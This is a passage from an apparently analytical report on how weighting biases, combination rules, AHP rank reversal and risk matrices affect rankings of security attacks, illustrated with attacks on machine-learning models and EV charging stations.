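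Another problem is that part of the weight comes from the numbers the analyst assigns to the words on the scale, rather than from what the expert believes. Pöyhönen describes an experiment in which some comparisons used the standard scale, where "strongly more important" stands for 5, and others used a "balanced" scale, where it stands for 2.33. People chose that phrase about equally often, 22% of the time with the standard scale and 18% with the balanced one. For two criteria, choosing it gives the more important one a weight of 0.83 on the standard scale and 0.70 on the balanced scale.

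AHP questions also usually leave out the ranges, according to Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*. An expert who calls impact "twice as important" has then given an exchange rate without units, however consistent the other answers are. (The method can also reverse the order of two alternatives when a third joins the list, which depends on how it combines ratings and belongs with the combination rules below.)

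### Whether people adjust for the range

Most experiments suggest that experts change their weights too little when a criterion's range changes, so omitting the range from the question is probably more than a minor fault.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the attribute ranges and compared two ways of getting weights, direct questions about ratios and a statistical regression. With both methods, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires, and the shortfall was larger with direct questions. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments with three methods. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range, while swing weights and trade-off weights changed, but less than the theory requires.

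Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects the results on an index that is 1 if people adjust their weights fully and 0 if they do not adjust them at all:

| Experiment | Method | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Nitzsch and Weber | Direct ratios and regression | 0.17 to 0.75, mean 0.34 |
| Fischer | Direct importance | 0.12 |
| Fischer | Swing weighting | 0.62 |
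| Fischer | Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 |

AHP seems to belong near the bottom of this table. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* compared it with direct ratios, swing weights and trade-offs. The study used a version of AHP in which people evaluate the options before they weight the criteria, but AHP weights and direct ratios were still significantly less sensitive to range than swing weights and trade-offs.

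An index of 0.62 can still be too low, as one of Monat's examples shows. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a local scale, the cheapest car gets 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0, so the cheapest wins by 7.0 to 3.0 over the most expensive, even though it saves only $200 and is worst or joint worst on everything else. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car would win by a wide margin. Monat's weights for an index of 0.62 put price at 0.51, and with them the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

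The same thing could happen when scoring jailbreaks against one chatbot. If they would all do roughly the same harm, a local impact scale stretches trivial differences over the full 10 points, and an expert who considers impact the most important criterion in general will give those differences most of the weight.

Some evidence points the other way. Monat reports an experiment by Goldstein in which graduate students changed their weights when the range of apartment rents changed, though Goldstein did not check whether the changes were the right size. Beattie and Baron found no response to range in five of six experiments, and the exception used artificial scales that people could not relate to anything they knew. Ratings of attacks on AI agents are also fairly unfamiliar, so experts might pay more attention to stated ranges there than when buying a car, but this is a guess.

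Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested an early form of the question in two experiments and also found that the weights hardly changed with the range. They interpreted this more charitably, suggesting that people judge importance with a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their answer when an odd option is added. Monat starts from a similar idea, that people think in terms of general importance, and proposes letting them give importance weights while putting the ratings on a global scale whose ends the decision maker finds natural.

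This would remove the need for experts to adjust for each new list. It works only if the expert has in mind the same range as the form, which is doubtful when several experts share a form. It seems safer to state the ends of a global scale and then ask swing questions about them. If the expert gives points to the stated swings, those points are exactly the weights that the scale needs, so the method doesn't correct for range twice, contrary to Monat's objection.

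### Splitting a criterion

Splitting a criterion into parts also leads experts to give it more weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how people's weights change when objectives are split into more detailed ones. Marttunen and colleagues list their study as one of five experiments on this splitting bias, all of which found different weights for split and unsplit objectives. The bias has appeared even when experimenters told people to avoid it.

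Pöyhönen gives an example of its size. When people weighted two branches of a set of criteria, each branch got about half the weight on average. When they instead weighted the two parts of one branch and the four parts of the other separately, the branch with four parts got 0.64 of the weight in total.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain this by supposing that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Attack scoring is prone to this because the attack potential method divides feasibility into five factors, while impact is often a single number. Suppose an expert thinks the weights should be 0.6 for impact and 0.4 for feasibility, but moves only halfway from equal weights towards those values. With two criteria, impact gets 0.55. If the form lists the five feasibility factors separately,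 the expert starts from one-sixth for each of the six criteria, and impact gets only 0.38. The layout of the form will then make the ranking favour easy attacks over harmful ones.

The usual remedy is to weight in stages, first impact against feasibility as a whole, then the five feasibility factors against each other. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) recommends this, along with asking experts for ratios instead of having them divide up points. But weighting in stages can cause a different distortion. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions and found signs that the method is sensitive to branches of unequal size. If feasibility and relevance each get a third of the weight, and feasibility has five factors while relevance has one, then the single relevance question counts five times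 as much as the average feasibility factor. The team should check whether it wants that difference.

Group averages make the bias look more uniform than it is. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that averages of weights tend towards equality and do not describe any individual. One person whose answers went into the 0.64 average gave the larger branch 0.77 when it was whole and 0.79 when it was split. A later experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) found that splitting could lower a criterion's weight as well as raise it. So a team cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the weight of every split criterion. It has to ask the same expert to weight the criterion both whole and split, and discuss any difference.

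### When equal weights are enough

All this effort might matter little if the exact weights hardly affect the result. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the classic evidence for that view. The article compares expert judgement with weighted sums of the same information, using either weights fitted to past outcomes or equal weights. The numbers below are correlations with what happened, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

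| Outcome | Experts | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the experts in all three rows, though the experts' figure in the last row comes from only 23 students. They also did better than the fitted weights in two of them, but clearly worse in the patient study, which had by far the most data. Even random weights, with only the direction of each variable fixed, did better on average than the experts in these three cases. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which variables to look at but bad at combining them.

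The result depends on several conditions, and attack scoring meets only some of them. Someone has to know which variables matter and whether each raises or lowers the outcome. This is mostly true of attacks, since more harm and less effort make an attack more urgent, other things equal. A higher value on one variable must also predict a higher outcome whatever the values of the others. Impossible attacks break this rule, as the previous section showed, but a filter can remove them. Milder interactions between variables may reduce accuracy only slightly. In another of Dawes's cases, the true value was a sum of products, and equally weighted scores still had a correlation of 0.97 with it.

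Dawes also requires the variables to be standardised, meaning put on scales with the same spread. He calls equal weighting without this "nonsensical". Equal weights don't avoid the problem of ranges. If impact ratings vary from 1 to 10 and relevance ratings only from 6 to 8, differences in the equally weighted total come almost entirely from impact. Standardising fixes this, but it ties the weights to the current list of attacks, as a local scale does.

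The condition most likely to fail is that the variables must not be negatively correlated. Dawes notes that for two uncorrelated variables X and Y with the same spread, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so quite different weights give similar rankings. For a correlation r between X and Y, the general formula is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

At r = −0.5 the two scores have a correlation of 0.50, and at r = −0.8 it is zero. Harm and ease may well be negatively correlated among attacks, since defenders protect the most important assets more heavily. The correlation between harm and ease is likely to be even more negative among the attacks that compete for the top of the list. Once a team sets aside every attack that is both less harmful and harder than some other attack, the more harmful of any two that remain is also the harder one, as with the database theft and the password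 trick.

How to set weights also depends on what they are for. Dawes's studies used them to predict an outcome, and fitted weights needed roughly 15 to 20 cases per variable before they reliably beat equal ones. For three criteria, that means 45 to 60 attacks with known results. A team could collect these for feasibility by recording which attacks succeed in tests. Until it has enough cases, equal weights on standardised factors are a sensible default. But records of past attacks can't show how much a leak of medical data should count against an hour of downtime. Someone has to choose that weight to reflect what the organisation values.

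Dawes does recommend equal weights for one dispute of this kind. In the 1970s, Denver's officials could not agree on how to weigh a police bullet's stopping power against the risks of injury to the person shot and to bystanders. Researchers weighted the three equally, and the city adopted the bullet they found, which was better than the existing one on all three counts. That bullet would have beaten the old one under any positive weights, so equal weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both stopping power and harm. Different weights could have led to a different choice among those eight.

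A security team can use this to decide where careful weighting is worth the time. It can rank its attacks once with equal weights and once with the experts' swing weights, using the same stated ranges, and look for pairs that change places. If a pair keeps its order, the team doesn't need to debate which of the two sets of weights to use for it. If the order changes, asking the experts whether they would rather stop the more harmful attack or the easier one is probably more useful than refining the weights to another decimal place.

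## Sums, products, outranking and gates

The same ratings and weights can produce different rankings, depending on the rule that combines them. The simplest rules add or multiply the ratings. Others measure each attack's distance from an ideal, compare attacks in pairs, or drop any attack that fails a condition.

### Adding and multiplying

If an attack has ratings r₁ to rₙ on n criteria, and the weights w₁ to wₙ sum to 1, then

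weighted sum = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

weighted product = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × … × rₙ^wₙ

Suppose a team rates three attacks on a machine-learning model from 0 to 10 on each of three equally weighted criteria. An attack's weighted sum is the average of its ratings. Its weighted product is the cube root of the product of its ratings, which ranks the attacks in the same order as the product itself.

| Attack | Impact | Feasibility | Relevance | Average | Product |
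|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 9 | 2 | 7 | 6.00 | 126 |
| Evasion by repeated queries | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 | 180 |
| Theft of a well-guarded model file | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6.33 | 0 |

The average puts theft first and evasion last, and the product does the exact opposite.

The rules differ in how far a high rating on one criterion can compensate for a low rating on another. In a weighted sum, it always can, at a fixed rate set by the weights, so theft's high impact and relevance make up for its feasibility of 0.

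A weighted product assumes that percentage changes in scores matter, rather than changes in points. Raising the feasibility of poisoning from 2 to 3 increases its product by half. Its impact would have to rise from 9 to 13.5, which is off the scale, to have the same effect. For evasion, raising feasibility from 6 to 7 increases the product by less than raising impact by one point. If any score is zero, the product is zero regardless of the other scores.

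The best reason to multiply is that expected loss is a product of the chance of an attempt, the chance that it succeeds, and the loss if it does. If relevance, feasibility and impact are proportional to these three quantities, the plain product ranks attacks by expected loss. With unequal weights, the ranking can differ. If impact has a higher weight, for example, doubling the loss raises the score more than doubling the chance of success, although both double the expected loss. A company that one large loss could bankrupt may want the extra weight on impact, but it should choose it deliberately.

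Adding the parts of a loss makes more sense than multiplying them. An attack that leads to a $10 million fine but no downtime costs $10 million, whereas multiplying the two harms would give zero. A team can therefore add up the losses from an attack and multiply the total by the chances.

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, object to multiplying because a low value on an unimportant criterion can produce a larger factor than a high value on an important one. For example, a value of 0.2 with a weight of 0.1 gives 0.2^0.1 = 0.85, while a value of 0.5 with a weight of 0.9 gives only 0.5^0.9 = 0.54. They call this absurd, but it seems harmless, since a factor near 1 only means that the criterion takes little off the score. Their better objection is that multiplying gives the wrong answer if the quantities are additive.

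A more practical problem with the product is its sensitivity near zero. If the team rated the feasibility of theft as 1, theft would score 90 and still come last. At 2 it would tie with evasion for first place, and at 3 it would lead by a wide margin. The team therefore needs to know whether 0 means "impossible" or just "very hard".

### Distances, pairs and gates

TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to the Ideal Solution) ranks alternatives by how close they are to an ideal. *A Global Cybersecurity Standardization Framework for Healthcare Informatics* (2024) uses it with AHP weights. When the alternatives are attacks, the "ideal" is the most urgent attack imaginable, and the steps are:

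1. Divide each rating by the square root of the sum of the squared ratings on that criterion, then multiply by the criterion's weight.
2. Take the highest resulting value on each criterion to form the ideal point, and the lowest to form the worst point.
3. Calculate each attack's straight-line distance to the ideal point, d⁺, and to the worst point, d⁻.
4. Rank the attacks by d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻), which is 1 at the ideal point and 0 at the worst.

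TOPSIS allows compensation, but squaring the gaps makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. Normalisation leaves the three attacks' values ranging from 0 to 0.95 on feasibility but only from 0.35 to 0.70 on impact, so feasibility has the most influence despite the equal weights, and evasion ranks first.

*A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) describes a variant, R-TOPSIS, in which the team sets each criterion's range in advance. With a range of 0 to 10 on every criterion, poisoning ranks first, though all three attacks score between 0.566 and 0.574.

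PROMETHEE and ELECTRE are outranking methods, which compare alternatives in pairs. In PROMETHEE, the analyst chooses a function for each criterion that turns the gap between two ratings into a degree of preference from 0 to 1. For attacks a and b, π(a, b) is the weighted sum of a's degrees of preference over b. With m attacks, the net flow of a is

Φ(a) = [Σ π(a, b) − Σ π(b, a)] / (m − 1),

where both sums run over all the other attacks.

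The preference function determines how much compensation is possible. If any lead counts as a full preference, a six-point lead in feasibility has the same effect as a one-point lead. If preference instead rises in proportion to the gap across the whole scale, ranking by net flow gives the same order as a weighted sum.

In the original version of ELECTRE, attack a outranks attack b if there is a good enough case that a is at least as urgent as b. The case is good enough if the criteria on which a rates at least as high as b have enough total weight and if b does not lead by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold, on any criterion.

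Suppose the required weight is 0.6 and the veto threshold is five points. Theft outranks poisoning, and poisoning outranks evasion, each with two of the three criteria in its favour. Theft also rates higher than evasion on two criteria, but evasion's six-point lead on feasibility triggers the veto. Evasion has only one criterion in its favour, so it doesn't outrank theft either, and the method leaves the pair unranked. This reflects the conflicting ratings but is little help to a team that can deal with only one of the two attacks.

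A gate is a simpler rule that sets an attack's score to zero if the attack fails a condition, and otherwise leaves the usual score unchanged. Unlike a veto, it does not depend on which other attack is in the comparison. A gate that stops attacks with a feasibility of 0 removes theft, and the average then ranks poisoning above evasion. High scores on other criteria cannot make up for failing the gate, but they can offset low scores without limit once an attack passes, so the exact threshold can matter a lot. If the gate required a feasibility of 3, poisoning would score zero at its current rating of 2 but come first if someone rated it 3.

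Here are the results for the three attacks, with equal weights throughout:

| Rule | Poisoning | Evasion | Theft | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.00 | 5.67 | 6.33 | Theft |
| Product | 126 | 180 | 0 | Evasion |
| TOPSIS | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.31 | Evasion |
| R-TOPSIS, ranges of 0 to 10 | 0.574 | 0.566 | 0.572 | Poisoning |
| PROMETHEE, any lead counts fully | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | Theft |
| Average with a gate at feasibility 0 | 6.00 | 5.67 | 0 | Poisoning |

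Each attack comes first under two of the six rules, so taking a vote among them would not help.

### Ranking threats to charging stations

*Decision-Support Framework for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment in EV Charging Infrastructure* (Grants, Kunicina and colleagues, *Energies*, 2026) uses AHP to set weights and PROMETHEE to rank threats to electric-vehicle charging stations.

The ranking uses three measures of network traffic as criteria. The weights, from a panel of five specialists, are 0.571 for packets sent by the source, 0.286 for total packets and 0.143 for total bytes. Port scanning, in which an attacker probes a system for ways in, came first with a net flow of 0.20. Identity spoofing scored 0.07 and firmware tampering −0.27.

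The ranking mostly reflects how much unusual traffic each threat produces, and none of the criteria measures harm. This makes it useful for spotting attacks but a poor guide to which threat to fix first. Tampering with a charger's firmware could give an attacker lasting control of it, while a port scan only gathers information. The criteria also overlap, since the total number of packets includes those the source sends.

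Grants and colleagues tested the method on about 25 hours of traffic from a model of a water treatment plant. The data contain about seven million flows (records of an exchange between two machines), of which 6.07% belong to attacks. They gave each flow a risk score and flagged flows that scored above 0.5. They report that this caught 95% of the attack flows, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

The reported AUC is 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen attack flow would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. A threshold on total bytes had an AUC of about 0.85. But total bytes is the criterion with the lowest weight, and a threshold on source packets would have been a stronger baseline.

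The reported figures are not quite consistent. Grants and colleagues also give a table in which the method catches 4,996 of 5,000 attack flows, or 99.9%, with no false alarms among 100,000 harmless flows. More importantly, separating attacks from harmless traffic is a different task from ranking threats by risk. About four-fifths of the attack flows are aggressive device scans, which suit these criteria because they send many packets. The data include no identity spoofing or firmware tampering, so the test cannot show whether the method ranks those threats correctly.

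Grants and colleagues acknowledge that the data come from a water plant and lack modern charging protocols, and they present the results as evidence that the method is feasible. That is fair for the detector, but the ranking of threats remains untested.

### How a copy can reverse a ranking

In PROMETHEE, TOPSIS and some forms of AHP, an attack's score depends on which other attacks are on the list. Adding one can therefore cause a rank reversal, a change in the order of two others. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published the best-known example in 1983. Schenkerman, in *Supermatrix in AHP*, gives the numbers, with three equally weighted criteria:

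| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score | Score with a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The original form of AHP, its distributive mode, divides each rating by the total for that criterion, so the ratings for each criterion sum to 1. The totals are 11, 11 and 18, and B scores (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18) / 3 = 0.47. Adding an exact copy of B raises the totals to 20, 12 and 27. B's score falls to (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27) / 3 = 0.29, which is below A's because A's falls only to 0.37.

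The copy nearly doubles the total on criterion 1, where B is strong, but hardly changes the total on criterion 2, where A is strong. A point used to count the same on both criteria, but now a point on criterion 2 counts 1.67 times as much as a point on criterion 1, although both weights are still one-third.

The reversal disappears if the weights change along with the totals. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* proposes linking weighting to normalisation in this way. With weights in the ratio 20:12:27, B leads A by 0.322 to 0.305, and adding up the original ratings gives the same order.

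A near-copy can also cause this problem. Adding an alternative rated (8, 1, 9), slightly worse than B on criterion 1 and equal on the others, still puts A ahead of B, by 0.37 to 0.30. Lists of attacks are prone to this because they often contain near-copies, such as two wordings of one jailbreak.

### The dispute over AHP

In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) called AHP's rankings "arbitrary". Dyer attributed this to an assumption, made in nearly all published uses of AHP, that people can set the weights of criteria independently of the alternatives. Dyer proposed combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, in which the weights reflect trade-offs between stated amounts on each criterion.

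Schenkerman gives an example in which the right answer is known. Three routes each have four stretches of road, and the goal is to rank them by total length:

| Route | Lengths of the stretches | Total | AHP score | AHP score with a fourth route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 9, 1, 3 | 14 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 9, 1, 9, 1 | 20 | 0.336 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 8, 1, 4, 5 | 18 | 0.344 | 0.246 |

With equal weights, AHP wrongly ranks route 3 as the longest. When a fourth route with stretches of 4, 1, 8 and 5 is added, AHP instead ranks route 1 as the longest, although it is the shortest.

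Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas had already answered such examples in 1987. According to Schenkerman, they argued that the weights in the route example depend on the alternatives, so the example needs a larger calculation called a supermatrix. This gives the right order, but Schenkerman proves that in such cases it works by undoing AHP's normalisation, so adding up the lengths is easier. For Belton and Gear's example, Harker and Vargas wanted to exclude the copy because it adds nothing to the choice. That doesn't help with near-copies unless someone decides how similar two alternatives can be before one is excluded.

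*An Exposition of the AHP* (Saaty, 1990) and *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer* (Harker and Vargas, 1990) responded to Dyer in the same issue of *Management Science*. *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies* (Zalkind, 2008) reports that Harker and Vargas argued that multiattribute utility theory also suffers from rank reversal, but adds that the theory appears to avoid the problem when people use swing weights.

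Saaty's main defence is that some reversals are reasonable. His paper *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* gives the example of a woman who slightly prefers hat A to hat B. When the shop assistant finds a second hat identical to A, the woman chooses B because she doesn't want to meet someone in the same hat. In Saaty's version, style has a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. A leads by 0.6 to 0.4 at first, but B leads by about 0.5 to 0.25 once there are two of A.

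However, the woman's judgements change in this example, unlike the judgements in Belton and Gear's. She first rates the hats as equally rare, then rates B as six times as rare after the copy appears. Any method would respond to such a large change in the ratings.

Zalkind makes the same distinction. A reversal is justified if the new alternative leads people to revise their assessments of the old ones, or of the criteria. It is unjustified if they have the chance to revise their assessments and don't, but the calculation still reverses the order. By this test, Saaty is right that a method should allow reversals, and Dyer is right to object to the ones that normalisation causes.

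*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that rank reversal does not in itself invalidate AHP but makes it necessary to identify the situations that suit the method. Ranking attacks by risk does not seem to suit it, because a data theft does as much harm whether it appears on the list once or twice, whereas a hat loses some of its appeal when there are two of them. Scarcity matters more for defences, since a second filter that blocks the same attacks as the first adds little.

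AHP's defenders also offer a repair called the ideal mode, which divides each rating by the highest rating on that criterion instead of by the total. In Belton and Gear's example, the highest rating on every criterion is 9, so B leads A by 0.70 to 0.67, and adding a copy of B doesn't change either score.

The ideal mode can still reverse a ranking if a new alternative has the highest rating on some criterion. Suppose we add D, rated (12, 1, 1). The divisor for criterion 1 rises from 9 to 12, and A now ranks above B, with 0.66 against 0.62, even though D scores only 0.41.

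Saaty and colleagues avoid this by keeping the divisors from the original list and letting later additions score above 1, so B stays ahead of A. But a team that had D on its list from the start would divide by 12 and put A ahead. Two teams could therefore give the same ratings to the same four attacks and still rank them differently because they found the attacks in different orders.

Rating the attacks on a global scale solves both problems, because a ranking by weighted sum or product of such ratings cannot reverse when the list of attacks changes. R-TOPSIS applies the same idea to TOPSIS. According to *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026), Kong traced the rank reversals in TOPSIS to its normalisation and its ideal points. A fixed scale keeps the order stable, but it does not show whether adding, multiplying or measuring distances is the right way to combine the ratings.

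### What sensitivity analysis can rescue

Methods can also agree closely. *A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods* (Nguyen, Pham and Vu, 2025) notes that methods often give different results for the same problem, and compares four of them on 30 Vietnamese banks. Two of the four had rank correlations of 0.9996 and 0.9984 with an existing bank rating system, where 1 would mean identical orders.

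Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of 30 still leaves a correlation of 0.9996 with the original ranking. The swap hardly matters in the middle of the list, but it changes the decision if the two are at the top and there is money for only one. The benchmark was also another rating system, not a record of which banks failed, so the correlations measure how closely the rankings agree with that system and not how accurate they are.

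In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the number assigned to a verbal answer can change the ranking. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) examines a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared features of a space habitat in pairs. NASA's manual converts "more important" into a 2. Among six of the features, this ranks trash removal above a room table, with weights of 0.163 and 0.162. If "more important" becomes a 6, the table ranks higher, 0.147 to 0.137, though the astronauts' answers have not changed. The reversal occurs with AHP's usual eigenvector calculation, while the geometric mean gives the two features equal weight at either value.

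Sensitivity analysis tests how far such choices affect a ranking, usually by changing the weights. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) uses a formula for the smallest change that reverses a pair, and applies it to all 3,570 pairs of 85 retired coal sites. For a weighted sum, alternatives i and j tie when the weight on criterion k falls by

(Sⱼ − Sᵢ) / (rⱼₖ − rᵢₖ),

where S is a score and r a rating. A negative result means that the weight must rise.

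For theft (i) and poisoning (j), the result for feasibility is (6.00 − 6.33) / (2 − 0) = −0.17. The weight on feasibility must rise from 0.33 to 0.50, or to 0.43 after rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Evasion overtakes both attacks at a lower weight, so any weight above 0.43 gives the same order as the product. A team that cannot justify choosing a weight of 0.33 over one of 0.45 should not rely on the average to rank these attacks.

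An analyst can also vary the ratings. If each rating in the three-attack table could take either of two values, there would be 2⁹ = 512 versions to check. With 25 uncertain ratings, there would be over 33 million. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* gives this exponential growth as the reason for its method, but a random sample of the combinations would often be enough to find the unstable pairs.

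A team can also vary the method. *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach* (2025) presents software for comparing the rankings that different methods and data transformations produce. If the rankings all agree, the team can stop debating which method to use, but otherwise it has to decide how the criteria actually combine, for example whether zero feasibility means zero risk.

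None of these tests can make up for a missing criterion. Grants and colleagues changed their weights by up to 30%, and port scanning still ranked first and firmware tampering last. Changing only the weight on source packets by that much moves it between 0.48 and 0.63 after rescaling, a fairly narrow range. Even if they tried every possible set of weights, they would still be ranking the threats by their traffic, because harm is not among the criteria.

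## Arithmetic on ratings and the faults of risk matrices

Adding or multiplying ratings treats them as quantities, but many ratings only put attacks in order. If one attack gets a 4 for impact and another gets a 2, the first does more harm, though not necessarily twice as much. Risk matrices combine a likelihood rating with an impact rating, often as if both were quantities, and can rank a small risk above a much larger one.

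### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 S. S. Stevens divided scales into four types and listed the statistics that each type permits, according to *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (2024). A nominal scale only names categories, such as "evasion" and "poisoning". The other three types can all rank attacks:

| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | Safe arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
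| Ordinal | Order | Low, medium, high | None |
| Interval | Order and the size of gaps | Degrees Celsius | Adding and averaging |
| Ratio | Order, gaps and a true zero | Dollars, probabilities | Multiplying as well |

Suppose a team rates two attacks from 1 to 5 on impact and feasibility, and knows only the order of the five levels. It could just as well number the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

| Attack | Impact | Feasibility | Total | Total with new labels |
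|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 + 8 = 12 |

B has the higher total under the first set of labels, and A has the higher total under the second. Both sets keep the levels in the same order, so the team has no reason to trust one set of totals over the other.

Multiplying ratings requires a scale with a true zero as well as equal gaps between levels. On a scale from 1 to 5, an attack rated 5 and 1 on two criteria has a product of 5, and an attack rated 2 and 2 has a product of 4. If the team numbers the same levels from 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 1, and the order reverses.

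A team can add ratings together if it chooses the numbers so that equal gaps stand for equal differences in harm or effort. The uneven points in the attack potential method are a deliberate attempt at this, although they are still judgements.

### A matrix that ranks two attacks wrongly

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each cell has a colour, a score or both, and the score is often the product of the two ratings. Here are the bands for a five-by-five matrix at an imaginary company:

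| Rating | Chance of the loss this year | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1% | Up to $10,000 |
| 2 | Over 1%, up to 10% | Over $10,000, up to $100,000 |
| 3 | Over 10%, up to 30% | Over $100,000, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Over 30%, up to 70% | Over $1 million, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 70% | Over $10 million |

Attack P has a 5% chance of causing a $20 million loss, so it scores 2 × 5 = 10. Attack R has an 80% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, so it scores 5 × 3 = 15. R ranks higher, but its expected loss is $160,000, while P's is $1 million.

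R is 16 times as likely as P and does one-hundredth of the damage. The ratings turn these ratios into 5/2 and 3/5, which shrinks the difference in damage far more than the difference in likelihood. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them doesn't help, since R still scores higher, at 8 to P's 7.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with these methods, including risk inversion, and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative risk assessment.

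### Cox's conditions for a coherent matrix

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how far a matrix's colours can agree with expected loss. Cox's three conditions, as set out in Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, are roughly these:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
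- **Betweenness:** a risk that grows in both likelihood and impact cannot go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, because lines of equal expected loss are curved and cell edges are straight, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Weak consistency alone rules out a red cell that shares an edge with a green one. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1, and a green cell meets a red cell where impact is 0.5. A risk with an impact of 0.45 and a likelihood of 0.95 is green, yet its expected loss of 0.43 is higher than the 0.30 of a red risk with an impact and likelihood of 0.55. A coherent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

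With three colours and a three-by-three grid, only one colouring meets all the conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

Even this matrix guarantees the order of two risks only if one is red and the other green. If the bands divide each axis into equal thirds, a green risk can be as high as 0.33 and a yellow one as low as 0.11. For risks spread evenly over that grid, about 12% of pairs (2 × 1/9 × 5/9) have one red and one green risk. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. The colours will often rank other pairs correctly too, but a user can't tell which ones.

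The imaginary company's matrix fails the first condition if scores of 15 or more are red and scores of 4 or less are green. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $100,000, but it scores 4 (1 × 4) and is green. A 75% chance of losing $120,000 has a smaller expected loss of $90,000, but it scores 15 (5 × 3) and is red.

Real matrices have the same fault. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices, and every one broke at least one of Cox's rules.

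Matrices also give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. Thomas and Bratvold's group point to an oil industry matrix whose top category starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss would fall in the same category as a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout.

### Worse than chance

The most serious charge against matrices concerns risks for which likelihood and impact are negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, in which

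frequency = z − severity.

The matrix is two-by-two. A risk is low if both ratings are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Here are three risks with z = 0.75 and the line between low and high at 0.5 on both axes:

| Severity | Frequency | Category | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

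With these numbers, every medium risk is below 0.125 and every low risk is at least 0.125. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between the two categories wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get about half right.

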